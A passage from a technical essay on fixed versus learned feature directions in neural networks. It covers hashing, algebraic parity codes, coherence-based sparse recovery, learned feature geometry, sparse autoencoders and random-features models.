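The first sum is the true inner product, because each sign multiplies itself and s(i)² = 1. The second sum covers pairs of different features that share a coordinate. For each pair, s(i)s(j) is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the second sum averages to zero. Without signs, every collision between two positive strengths would push the result up. For unit-length vectors, the error has a variance of at most about 2/d, so it is usually around 1/√d, much as with random projection.

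Suppose a hash function assigns both "French" and "legal" to coordinate 7, with signs + and −. A French legal text with strengths 3 and 1.5 puts 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 there, so "French" reads as 1.5 instead of 3. If the signs had matched, it would have read as 4.5. The two readings average to the correct value of 3, but only across different possible hash functions. A network always uses the same hash function, so in this network "legal" always lowers the reading of "French" by the full strength of "legal".

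With more features than coordinates, some features must collide, so the coherence of an overcomplete hashed dictionary is always 1, the worst possible value. Hashing is still usable because a collision matters only when both features are active, and matters little when each is a small part of the vector. Freksen, Kamma and Larsen (2018) worked out the exact trade-off in *Fully Understanding the Hashing Trick*. To keep any given vector's squared length within 10% of its true value in 99% of draws, hashing needs about 20,000 dimensions, while dense random signs need about 1,300. The hard cases are vectors with around 19 equally strong features. Any one collision among them changes the squared length by 2/19, slightly more than 10%, and 171 pairs could collide. With hundreds of equally strong features, a single collision changes the squared length very little.

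A designer can reduce the effect of collisions by hashing each feature c times and scaling each copy by 1/√c. Two features then overlap fully only if all their copies collide. With c = 1 this is ordinary feature hashing, and as c approaches d the directions come to resemble the dense random signs. Weinberger and colleagues first published a theorem implying that more copies could make the error arbitrarily small without more dimensions. This contradicts Alon's lower bound, and they retracted the theorem and explained the error in a later version of the paper.

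Their experiment still worked well. They trained spam filters on 3.2 million emails from 433,167 users, with a vocabulary of 40 million words. Giving each user a personal copy of every word produces about 16 trillion possible features, which they hashed into 4.2 million coordinates, or nearly 4 million possible features per coordinate. About 30% less spam got through than with a single shared filter that had more coordinates than words. Collisions did less harm because most of the possible features never occur, and because the filter learned its weights with the collisions already in place, so it could adjust to the harmful ones. Some language models use hashing in a similar way to represent tokens, although the usual method is a learned table with one row per token.

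### Directions from parities

Random signs leave a few pairs of directions that overlap too much, and hashing leaves many. Mack and colleagues avoid such pairs with a code that needs almost no storage. They write the index i of a feature in binary, as a column of r bits, and multiply it modulo 2 by a fixed binary matrix M with d rows and r columns. Entry k of the result is 0 if row k of M and the index share 1s in an even number of positions, and 1 if the number is odd. Each 0 becomes +1/√d in the feature's direction, and each 1 becomes −1/√d.

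The construction works because of a link between two operations. XOR, written ⊕, compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Let p and q be the parities of indices i and j at some row of M. The parity of i ⊕ j at that row is p + q modulo 2, because a position where both indices have a 1 adds two to the combined count and drops out of the XOR, which leaves the parity the same. The corresponding sign is

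(−1)^(p+q) = (−1)^p · (−1)^q

The sign pattern of i ⊕ j is the entrywise product of the patterns of i and j. The inner product of directions i and j is the sum of that product's entries divided by d, so it depends only on i ⊕ j. A dictionary with m directions has about m²/2 pairs but only m − 1 different values of i ⊕ j, so checking those values is enough.

An example with eight dimensions and six-bit indices, and therefore 64 features, is small enough to work by hand. The table lists the rows of M and the parities for indices 5, 8 and 5 ⊕ 8 = 13.

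| Row of M | Index 5 (000101) | Index 8 (001000) | Index 13 (001101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 010 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth row, 011110, shares one 1 with index 5 and one with index 8, both odd counts. It shares two with index 13, an even count, as the rule requires. In signs, direction 5 is (+ − + − + + − −)/√8 and direction 8 is (+ − + − + − + −)/√8. They agree at six coordinates and differ at two, so their inner product is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. The last column gives the same answer, since it has six 0s and two 1s. The inner product of any two different directions among the 64 is either 0 or ±½.

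### Why no pair overlaps much

This is a problem from the theory of error-correcting codes. A code is a set of binary strings, and the distance between two strings is the number of places where they differ. If two strings of length d are at distance Δ, the corresponding directions agree at d − Δ coordinates and differ at Δ, so their inner product is 1 − 2Δ/d, which is zero when Δ = d/2. Error correction requires all distances to be large, but in a dictionary they should all be close to d/2, because strings that differ almost everywhere give nearly opposite directions, which interfere as much as nearly identical ones.

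In a linear code, the XOR of any two strings is also in the code, and its number of 1s equals the distance between the two strings. So all the overlaps are small if every string except the all-zero one has nearly as many 1s as 0s. Even a random M comes fairly close to this balance. Since only m − 1 strings can have too many or too few 1s, instead of m²/2 pairs that can overlap too much, the coherence for 4.2 million directions in 2,048 dimensions falls from about 0.17 to about 0.12.

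Mack and colleagues do better with a known code, which they say the language model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. It requires d to be a power of two, d = 2^t, and labels each coordinate with a different string ξ of t bits. These strings form a finite field, a number system in which addition is XOR and every nonzero element has an inverse. When d = 8, 010 stands for the polynomial z and 101 for z² + 1, and multiplication follows the rule z³ = z + 1. Their product, z³ + z, therefore equals 1, so they are inverses. Each row of M is ξ followed by its inverse ξ⁻¹, so the third row of the table is 010 101. The inverse of zero is defined as zero. An index then has 2t bits, which gives 2^(2t) = d² features.

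If two indices differ only in their first t bits, the overlap between their directions depends on the parity of a fixed set of bits of ξ. Exactly half of all t-bit strings ξ give an odd parity, so the two directions are perpendicular. The same holds if the indices differ only in their last t bits, because the inverses of ξ also run through all t-bit strings.

That leaves indices that differ in both halves. Their overlap depends on some bits of ξ combined with some bits of ξ⁻¹, and inversion scrambles the bits so well that the two selections are nearly unrelated. The sum of the resulting signs over all nonzero ξ is known as a Kloosterman sum. Lachaud and Wolfmann proved in 1987, by counting the points on an elliptic curve, that it always lies between −2√d and 2√d. The coordinate ξ = 0 has the sign + in every direction and adds 1. The absolute inner product is therefore at most

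(2√d + 1)/d = 2/√d + 1/d

Indices with the same last t bits give d mutually perpendicular directions, so the dictionary consists of d complete sets of axes. The squared inner products of any unit vector with one complete set add up to 1, so those of a dictionary direction with the whole dictionary add up to d. The direction itself contributes 1 to this sum, so its average squared overlap with the other d² − 1 directions is (d − 1)/(d² − 1) = 1/(d + 1). This is the square of the Welch bound and the lowest possible average. The largest overlap between two directions is only about twice the root-mean-square value.

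For d = 2,048, the construction guarantees that no two of its 4.2 million directions overlap by more than 0.045. M has 2,048 rows and 22 columns, so it fits in less than 6 kilobytes, while the full dictionary would have 8.6 billion entries. Mack and colleagues replace the first d directions with the coordinate axes in the dictionary they use. An axis overlaps each code direction by exactly 1/√d, so the bound still holds.

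### How many active features can be recovered

Coherence leads to a classical guarantee. If k features are active and

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then it is possible to recover exactly which features are active, and how strongly, from the activation vector alone. One method that succeeds is orthogonal matching pursuit. It takes the inner product of the vector with every direction, picks the direction with the largest absolute result, subtracts the best fit using the directions picked so far, and repeats.

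Let A be the largest absolute strength among the k active features. The strongest feature's reading is at least A − (k − 1)μA, because each of the other k − 1 active features can lower it by at most μA. An inactive feature's reading is at most kμA. The strongest feature therefore has the larger reading whenever (2k − 1)μ < 1, which rearranges to the condition above, so the first pick is always an active feature. The remainder after subtraction is still a combination of the same k directions, so the argument applies again, and k steps find them all. *Sparse Recovery Beyond Compressed Sensing* (2019) credits Donoho and Elad with the same threshold for a different method, ℓ1-minimisation.

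Here is what the condition guarantees for 4.2 million directions in 2,048 dimensions:

| Dictionary | Coherence | Active features guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed feature hashing | 1 | 0 |
| Independent random signs | about 0.17 | 3 |
| Parities with a random M | about 0.12 | 4 |
| Parities with the algebraic M | at most 0.045 | 11 |
| Hypothetical dictionary at the Welch bound | 0.022 | 23 |

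Eleven active features is few for a language model. No argument based on coherence alone can guarantee more than about √d/2 active features, because μ can't be much below 1/√d. *Recovery of Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (2011) calls this limit the square-root bottleneck.

*Quantum Sparse Recovery and Quantum Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) notes that the condition is sharp for some dictionaries, and the eight-dimensional code is another example. Its coherence of ½ guarantees recovery of only one active feature. With two, the answer can be ambiguous, because directions 0 and 9 add up to the same vector as directions 4 and 13. Random Gaussian directions in eight dimensions would allow four active features without this ambiguity. The regularity that keeps the code's overlaps small also creates these equal sums. In 2,048 dimensions, the coherence bound rules out any such relation among fewer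 than 24 directions, but relations among 24 or more may exist.

### Typical interference and compressed sensing

The worst case requires all the overlaps to be as large as possible and their contributions to have the same sign. If the active features are selected at random, their contributions partly cancel. A sum of k roughly independent terms of size 1/√d has a typical size of √(k/d). With 11 features at strength 1 in 2,048 dimensions, the typical size is 0.07, compared with a worst case of 0.49 for the algebraic code. With 100 features, it is 0.22, compared with 4.5.

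Whether 0.22 is small enough depends on the task. If a later layer looks for one particular feature and counts it as active when its reading is above ½, the layer will be wrong about 1% of the time when the feature is absent, which may be tolerable. But an encoder that applies the same test to all 4.2 million features would report around 50,000 that aren't there. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that a claim about recovery needs both a model of the inputs and a procedure for reading them.

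Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives a formula for the second task. For any given set of k active features with strengths up to 1, and no other noise, random directions keep every one of the m readings within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The required dimension grows with k here, whereas a guarantee that covers every set of k features at once needs a dimension that grows roughly with k². The advantage is small at lower dimensions. With 2,048 dimensions, 4.2 million features, ε = ½ and δ = 1%, the formula allows 12 active features, while the algebraic code guarantees 11 in every case. With 16,384 dimensions and d² features, the formula allows 82 and the code guarantees 32.

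Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, needs d to grow only in proportion to k and still covers the worst case. It looks for a set of strengths that explains the whole vector, instead of reading each feature separately. ℓ1-minimisation finds the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce the vector exactly. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states the central theorem that, with high probability, a random Gaussian dictionary allows exact recovery of every combination of k features once d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k). If the constant were 2, 2,048 dimensions would be enough for about 95 active features out of 4.2 million. The proof relies on restricted isometry, the property that the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every sparse list of strengths. Random dictionaries have this property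 at this scale with high probability, while the coherence bound for the parity code establishes it only up to around √d active features.

ℓ1-minimisation takes more computation than a single network layer can do, because it solves an optimisation problem over all m features for every token. Garg and colleagues proved that no purely linear readout can match it. Even with the best possible directions and reading vectors, accurate readings for every set of k features require d to grow almost as fast as k², and adding a bias and an activation function doesn't reduce this requirement much. Several layers could do more, and Vompa points to a proof that transformers can carry out iterative recovery methods.

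The same paper by Garg and colleagues also shows that low coherence is not strictly necessary, because a layer can read a feature with a vector that differs from the feature's own direction. Adding the same long vector to every direction in a good dictionary makes the directions almost parallel and raises the coherence to nearly 1. But reading vectors that are nearly perpendicular to the added vector are barely affected by it, so they recover the features about as well as before. A fixed dictionary with high coherence may therefore work well if training can set the reading vectors and if noise and normalisation don't obscure the small differences between the directions.

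## What learned directions store in their angles

A low-coherence dictionary, such as the algebraic code of Mack and colleagues, keeps the overlap between every pair of features small, whether the features are "cat" and "dog" or "cat" and "invoice". Training rarely spreads directions this evenly. Important features get more room than others, related features often point partly the same way, and some sets of features form circles or other curves. A dictionary with nearly equal angles can't hold most of this structure, so a network that uses one has to get any benefit of the structure another way or do without it.

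### Room for important features

Elhage and colleagues measure the room a feature gets by its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the feature's direction with its learned length, Ŵᵢ is the same direction at length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and two features that point in opposite directions have ½ each. In the algebraic code with 2,048 dimensions, the sum in the denominator is 2,048 for every feature, so each of the 4.2 million features gets 1/2,048 of a dimension, regardless of its importance.

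In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, each feature's share of the dimensions depended on the data. One network had to store 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. As the features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions first, while the most important kept dimensions of their own. A variant of the pentagon experiment used five equally important features, normally active 5% of the time. Making one feature more common moved the other four away from it, and making it rarer moved them closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement left it out and placed the other four in two opposite pairs.

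A network with a fixed dictionary can make up for some of this by writing an important feature at twice the strength. This halves the relative size of the interference that reaches the feature, but doubles the interference it causes for the other features.

### Features that occur together

Correlations between features also affect the angles between their directions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on features that always occurred together and found that training tended to place them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. When the features were active too often for that, training merged each pair into a single direction, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. This adds little error because the ReLU in the output turns negative readings into zero, so a feature that is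 active alone doesn't affect the output for its opposite.

A fixed code can reproduce the first of these arrangements, since training could in principle assign each group of co-occurring features to one of the algebraic code's sets of perpendicular axes. Elhage and colleagues saw much the same pattern in a network with learned directions, which had two groups of ten features in ten dimensions. Features in the same group had nearly perpendicular directions, and the overlaps were between features in different groups. But a low-coherence code has no side-by-side or opposite directions to assign.

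Those experiments treat overlap mainly as damage to be limited. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that with real text it can also help. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and trained an autoencoder to squeeze this list into a much shorter vector and rebuild it. The network's estimate for word i is

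f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ), summing over every j other than i

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not, wᵢ is its direction, and the sum is the interference. Suppose two words always occur together and share one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. With no bias, the estimate for either word when they occur is ½ + ½ = 1, and half of that correct answer comes from interference. The squared weights add up to 1, but they would add up to 2 if each word had its own dimension. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, therefore favours sharing.

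In the trained autoencoder, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near December. December therefore helped reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled out. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from its direction alone, but in 81% of the held-out passages containing the word, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

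A fixed dictionary doesn't have to lose this benefit. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder reads each word with the same vector that writes it, but a later layer with its own weights can read "Christmas" with the Christmas direction plus a small multiple of December's. In the ideal case, all the feature strengths depend on r underlying numbers, so that f = Uz for a fixed matrix U and a list z of length r. The hidden vector is then DUz. If D is a random dictionary with at least r dimensions, the columns of DU are almost certainly linearly independent, so a learned linear layer can recover z and then f exactly. Real text fits this model only approximately, and a random dictionary mixes in the weakest patterns of variation as noise, while a learned one can leave them out.

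Width also affects how much learned geometry a fixed dictionary could lose. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a network with 200 hidden dimensions but weaker ones with 800, although weight decay restored the clear clusters. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' standard, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. As width increased, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another before those for the Roman numerals did.

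### Where the angles come from

Fixing the angles before training would seem a small loss if they differed from one training run to the next. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the full set of angles between classes across ten runs of toy models. The correlation between runs was only 0.17–0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but it rose to 0.25–0.47 when they were correlated in pairs and 0.80–0.92 when they were correlated globally. When the data is correlated, then, it largely determines the angles.

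Two theories explain what the angles between learned directions record about language. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, and prove that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle in word embeddings. The circle remains even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months. They explain this by a hidden variable that controls the statistics, in this case the time of year. If it also affects which other words appear near each month, those words still carry information about the months' order.

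The other theory deals with hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from the observation that words closer together in a tree of categories occur together more often. They derive that the main axes of the embeddings should separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this pattern in word2vec, a simple embedding method, and in the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B.

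Related concepts in trained networks share large components. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) represented each concept in 44 vision and language models by the average activation over its examples. The cosine between a concept such as "dog" and its parent "mammal" averaged 0.72. The difference between child and parent was nearly perpendicular to the parent, and the difference vectors of two siblings had a cosine of about −0.30. If these averages held exactly, two sibling directions of length one would overlap by 0.72² − 0.30 × (1 − 0.72²), or about 0.37. The algebraic code allows at most 0.045 in 2,048 dimensions. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a parent's vector may be close to the average of its children's, and deviations from an average sum to zero. Average activations also aren't quite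 the same as feature directions.

The clearest sign that a shared component could be useful comes from a transformer with features for 4,516 street intersections. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that clusters of these features match the sets of legal moves at the intersections better than their locations on the map. For 61% of the features, the nearest other feature belonged to an intersection with the same legal moves. The mean cosine between features was 0.073, compared with 0.020 for random directions. A later layer choosing a legal move could read the component shared by intersections with the same legal moves, without a separate entry for each one.

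### Reading "furry" from 100 animals

Suppose 100 of a network's features stand for furry animals, the hidden vector has 1,000 dimensions, and a later layer needs to know whether any furry animal is present. If the animal directions are nearly perpendicular, the shortest reading vector that gives about 1 for each of them is their sum:

r = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀₀

This vector has length √100 = 10. An unrelated feature of strength 1 typically overlaps a unit vector by 1/√1,000, so it adds noise of about 10/√1,000 = √(N/d) = 0.32, where N = 100 is the number of animals and d = 1,000 is the number of dimensions.

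Now suppose training has given all the animals a common component c of size 0.5:

dᵢ = 0.5c + 0.87eᵢ

The vectors c and eᵢ have length one, and the eᵢ are nearly perpendicular to c and to one another. The layer can take the dot product of its input with 2c, which gives 1 for every animal. Because 2c has a length of only 2, each unrelated feature adds noise of about 2/√1,000 ≈ 0.06. With 20 unrelated features active and no animal, a layer that outputs "furry" when the dot product is above ½ would be wrong about 36% of the time in the first network and 4% in the second.

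The shared component c makes it only slightly harder for another layer to recognise an elephant in particular. That layer can ignore c and read along eᵢ/0.87, which is only 15% longer than the elephant direction.

Training can choose which fixed directions to use for the animals, but this helps only to a limited extent. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, the average of N directions has a squared length of at most 1/N + μ, and a component common to all of them can't be longer than that average. For the algebraic code with 1,024 dimensions, μ is at most 0.064, so 100 animals can share a component of at most 0.27. The noise would then be at least 0.12, about twice the noise with a component of 0.5, and even that would require every pair of animals to have the largest permitted overlap. A trainable matrix after the dictionary wouldn't help, because it only changes which reading vector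 the network applies.

However, a fixed dictionary has plenty of unused directions, so the network can make "furry" a feature of its own, active whenever one of the animals is. The reading vector then has length 1, and the noise per unrelated feature falls to 0.03, half that of the shared component. The error rate in the example drops to about 0.02%.

With a fixed dictionary, recording that an animal is furry takes one more active slot. This adds little interference, since going from 20 active features to 21 raises the typical noise in every other reading from 0.141 to 0.145. The extra slot matters more in a sparse bottleneck, where "furry" takes the place of another feature, and more so if each animal also needs "large", "four-legged" and "dangerous". Without a bottleneck, fixed and learned dictionaries hardly differ, because a single neuron can write the elephant direction plus half the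 furry direction. The resulting vector is much like the learned one, though a learned dictionary would describe it with one entry and a fixed dictionary with two.

### Animals or bundles of attributes

In an online discussion, interpretability researchers debated a more extreme case in which a model stores 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is a combination of the 50 attributes. Some circuits use the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Others use furriness to predict an allergy, or use size, which the model also applies to houses.

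The example comes from an argument that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations. An activation can be written as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but adding both sums counts everything twice. If researchers describe the activation by animals, a circuit that reads size has 1,000 small connections. If they describe it by attributes, a circuit for elephant facts has 50 connections. Using both descriptions at half strength gives the right total, but the strengths no longer match what the circuits read.

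The main objection was that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, because it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. A real elephant feature would need a label direction that stays the same whether the elephant is tiny, pink or furry. The reply was that the model can still add "tiny" to "elephant", with interference of about 1/√50, or 0.14, between the two. It can't add many attributes at once, but random directions in 50 dimensions couldn't support many active features either.

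Another critic imagined training the model further on a new attribute, such as an animal's Scrabble score. New circuits would read a bundle that includes the score, while old circuits would still read the old bundle, so nothing would link the two as "elephant". The proposer replied that ordinary feature directions can drift too. They also suggested a compromise, with 50 dimensions for attributes and 50 for random labels, but thought the original problem would remain, though they had not checked this carefully.

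A fixed low-coherence dictionary requires the network to give each animal its own label, as the critics wanted, and to store the attributes as separate features. The network can then represent a pink elephant easily, but an animal with all 50 attributes needs up to 51 active entries instead of one. The critics are probably right that this makes the features easier to understand. But that doesn't mean a network trained without the restriction would learn separate features, and if most circuits read only a few attributes, the bundle stores them more efficiently.

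### Circles and other curved features

Some circles don't depend on the angles between features. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, such as "this text mentions December", from value-coding features, which hold a number such as a latitude. They trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another. Its city embeddings formed a map even though every pair of cities occurred together equally often. Keeping only the two map coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, and removing them reduced it to 22%.

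A fixed dictionary suits value-coding features. The network can store latitude along one direction and longitude along another. It can store an angle θ the same way, as cos θ and sin θ. If strengths can't be negative, the network needs four directions, one for each sign of each coordinate, but only two are active at a time.

Fixed directions cause difficulty when a sparse code tiles the curve, meaning that it uses a separate feature for each part. Suppose a network has 365 nearly perpendicular features for the days of the year, and a later layer has to compute how close a date is to midsummer. The reading vector is then the sum of all 365 directions, each weighted by a cosine. Its length is √(365/2), or 13.5, so in 1,000 dimensions each unrelated feature adds noise of 0.43, compared with 0.03 if the network stores the cosine directly. The angles between the fixed directions also don't reflect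 that 3 March is closer to 4 March than to 9 October.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to tile. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), largely at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs spread each curve over many partly redundant features, although a few features could in principle span the curve's whole space. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit and others for the decade. Which features fired together revealed which ones belonged to the same curve, but the angles between their directions did not. Different tilings of one curve can also be equally good, which may explain some of the disagreement between SAE training runs.

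Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, compare this with a method that groups directions into blocks. Their block-sparse featurizers keep the few blocks with the largest total activity and let every direction within a chosen block take any value, positive or negative. They tested the method on artificial data with 128 known factors in 128 dimensions. Half the factors were straight lines and half were curved shapes such as circles and spheres, with four active at a time. On average, a single block recovered 93–97% of a factor's variance. An ordinary SAE recovered about 53%, even when they counted as many of its best-fitting directions as the factor needed.

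They trace the tiling to how an ordinary SAE measures sparsity, which is by counting active directions. Describing a circle in a plane exactly takes two active directions, but one is nearly enough if there are many to choose from. With 32 evenly spaced directions in the plane, using the nearest one keeps the squared error below 1%. A low-coherence dictionary can't do this, because neighbouring directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.98. It must either store the circle's coordinates, which takes two active directions, or use nearly perpendicular tiles and lose the circle.

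Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised sparse decoder achieves the better outcome, using the same k directions for a whole curve, if those directions span the curve's space, the reconstruction is accurate enough, and the coherence μ is less than 1/(2k − 1). The bound on μ is the classical recovery threshold in another form, so the algebraic code in 2,048 dimensions meets it for curves of up to 11 dimensions. The spanning condition is harder to meet, because in a network already trained without the dictionary, a curve is very unlikely to lie in the span of a few fixed directions. A network trained around the dictionary can learn to place the curve in such a span.

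The number of slots needed seems moderate, at least in vision. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions in the image model DINOv3, but the average block effectively used only two to four. They suggest this is because images are projections of a three-dimensional world, so the figure may not apply to language.

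Some features need more slots. InceptionV1 has a long-known family of neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle, and Fel and colleagues recovered the whole family as one block. The block's activity contained a circle that follows the angle through 360°, as well as patterns that repeat every 180° and every 120°. These three patterns accounted for 89% of the variance. Each fills a two-dimensional plane, so a fixed dictionary would need about six slots to store them.

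Blocks also let us specify which directions are active with fewer bits. If 32,768 directions are grouped into blocks of four, choosing 16 of the 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits, while choosing 64 directions individually takes about 664. A designer could group fixed directions in the same way. The artificial factors in Fel and colleagues' test lay in randomly chosen subspaces, so a curved feature doesn't need a special location. But the featurizers in that test learned their blocks, and Fel and colleagues did not train a network around fixed ones.

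## Random features: the cost of freezing when a feature fires

A network with a fixed dictionary still learns when each feature fires. A designer can also do the reverse, and freeze the firing rules while training decides what the network does with the features. Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here σ is an activation function such as ReLU. The reading weights wᵢ and bᵢ determine when neuron i fires and how strongly, so they define its feature function. The output weight aᵢ determines what the neuron adds to the result.

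Freezing the output weights barely limits what this network can compute. A ReLU neuron with an output weight of 3 is equivalent to one with an output weight of 1 and reading weights and bias three times as large, because 3 max(0, w · x + b) = max(0, 3w · x + 3b). The network can therefore compute the same functions with every aᵢ fixed at +1 or −1, if it has enough neurons of each sign. With p outputs, each aᵢ becomes a direction, and the network may need up to p neurons that fire together, each with a different frozen direction, to replace one neuron. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, add that training both layers may still be faster and generalise better.

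Freezing the reading weights is much more restrictive, because no neuron can then learn to detect anything new.

### A random layer with a linear readout

The standard version of this idea comes from kernel machines, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and the training examples. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are. Training a kernel machine on half a million examples could take days in 2007, when Rahimi and Recht proposed a faster method in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*.

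They draw D random vectors ω₁, …, ω_D from a Gaussian distribution and never change them. Each vector gives two features, a cosine and a sine:

z(x) = (1/√D) (cos ω₁·x, …, cos ω_D·x, sin ω₁·x, …, sin ω_D·x)

For two inputs x and y, the rule for the cosine of a difference gives

z(x) · z(y) = (1/D) Σ cos(ωⱼ · (x − y)) ≈ exp(−‖x − y‖²/2)

The expression on the right is the Gaussian kernel, the exact average of the cosine over all Gaussian vectors ω. With 1,000 random vectors, the approximation for a given pair of inputs has at most a 1.3% chance of being off by more than 0.1. The prediction is u · z(x), and training sets only the readout weights u. Training is a least-squares problem with a penalty on large weights, so it has a single best solution that a computer can find directly.

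The method was often as accurate as an exact kernel machine. On a census dataset for predicting income, 500 random vectors gave an error of 14.9% after nine seconds of training, compared with 15.1% after seven minutes for the exact method. On a dataset of forest types, however, 5,000 random vectors gave an error of 11.6%, while the exact method reached 2.2%. Rahimi and Recht closed this gap with a different set of frozen features. They laid randomly shifted grids of random coarseness over the input space and used the cell containing the input as a feature. The error fell to 2.2% with the same kind of linear readout. They explain that grid features preserve which inputs are close together, which helps when a task requires memorising many local exceptions. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which features are frozen, even when the readout can combine them freely.

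### Counting what random features can fit

Fixed random features can fit even a linear target poorly. Suppose the target is w* · x, where w* is an unknown unit vector in d dimensions, and the network has r random linear features wᵢ · x. Any readout of these features has the form w · x, where w lies in the r-dimensional space that the random vectors span. The projection of w* onto this space has an average squared length of only r/d. Yehudai and Shamir prove that with at most d/2 features and Gaussian inputs, the squared error is almost certain to be at least a quarter of the error from always guessing zero. If training could rotate the features, a single one aligned with w* would be enough to fit the target.

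The number of random features needed grows faster with the input dimension d when the target is curved. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a number of random features between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) can fit only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ. The error falls in steps when plotted against the number of features on a logarithmic scale, with a drop near each power of d.

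One of their test targets in 100 dimensions was

f(x) = x₁² + … + x₅₀² − x₅₁² − … − x₁₀₀²

This function has no linear part, so according to the theorem, a model with between a few hundred and nearly 100² = 10,000 random features should do no better than guessing a constant. Counting the quadratic patterns explains most of this. There are 5,050 different products xᵢxⱼ in 100 dimensions, but the sum of the squares is constant on the sphere, which leaves 5,049 independent patterns. Each random feature contains one fixed mixture of them, so 1,000 features can on average reproduce at most 1,000/5,049 of the target's variance, or about 20%. The real figure is lower because each feature also contains linear and higher-degree parts that the readout has to cancel. For a cubic target, the number of patterns rises to about 172,000.

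A trained network can approximate the quadratic target with a few neurons per coordinate, a few hundred in total, because training can align each neuron's weights with a single coordinate. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrated this with a cubic target in 30 and 50 dimensions. They gave each neuron a random reading weight on one randomly chosen coordinate and zero on the others, froze these weights and trained only the readout. The error was now far below that of a constant guess. A frozen layer can be good enough, but they had to know the target to design this one.

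Even one ReLU neuron is hard to approximate with random features. For the target max(0, w* · x) in d = 100 dimensions, the theorem implies that between about 100 and 10,000 random features leave about 27% of the variance unexplained, and between 10,000 and a million leave about 3%. A rough approximation is therefore feasible, but each further improvement multiplies the number of features by another factor of d.

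Yehudai and Shamir examine what happens when the imitation has to be very good. Their target neuron has reading weights of length d³ and a suitable bias, and its inputs are Gaussian. If r random features with readout weights uᵢ match it to within a squared error of 1/50, then

r · max |uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some positive constant c. Either the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with the dimension. The proof builds a rapidly oscillating wave out of a moderate number of ReLU neurons that share a direction. Almost any fixed function has a nearly zero correlation with such a wave if the wave's direction is random, because the peaks and troughs cancel. A moderate number of frozen features with moderate weights therefore can't reproduce the wave. If they could reproduce every ReLU neuron in it, they could reproduce the wave too, so at least one of those neurons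 must be out of reach.

The required accuracy is very high, since the target neuron's input typically varies by about d³, or a million in 100 dimensions. But the result covers almost any kind of frozen feature, including the outputs of deep random networks. Other researchers have proved that gradient descent can learn single neurons, so networks with frozen and trained features differ in what they can learn through training, not only in what they could represent with ideal weights.

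### Networks whose features barely move

A network can behave like a random-features model even if nobody freezes anything. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term lazy training for runs in which the loss falls but the weights hardly change. Near its starting weights w₀, a network h is approximately linear in its weights:

h(w) ≈ h(w₀) + ∇h(w₀) · (w − w₀)

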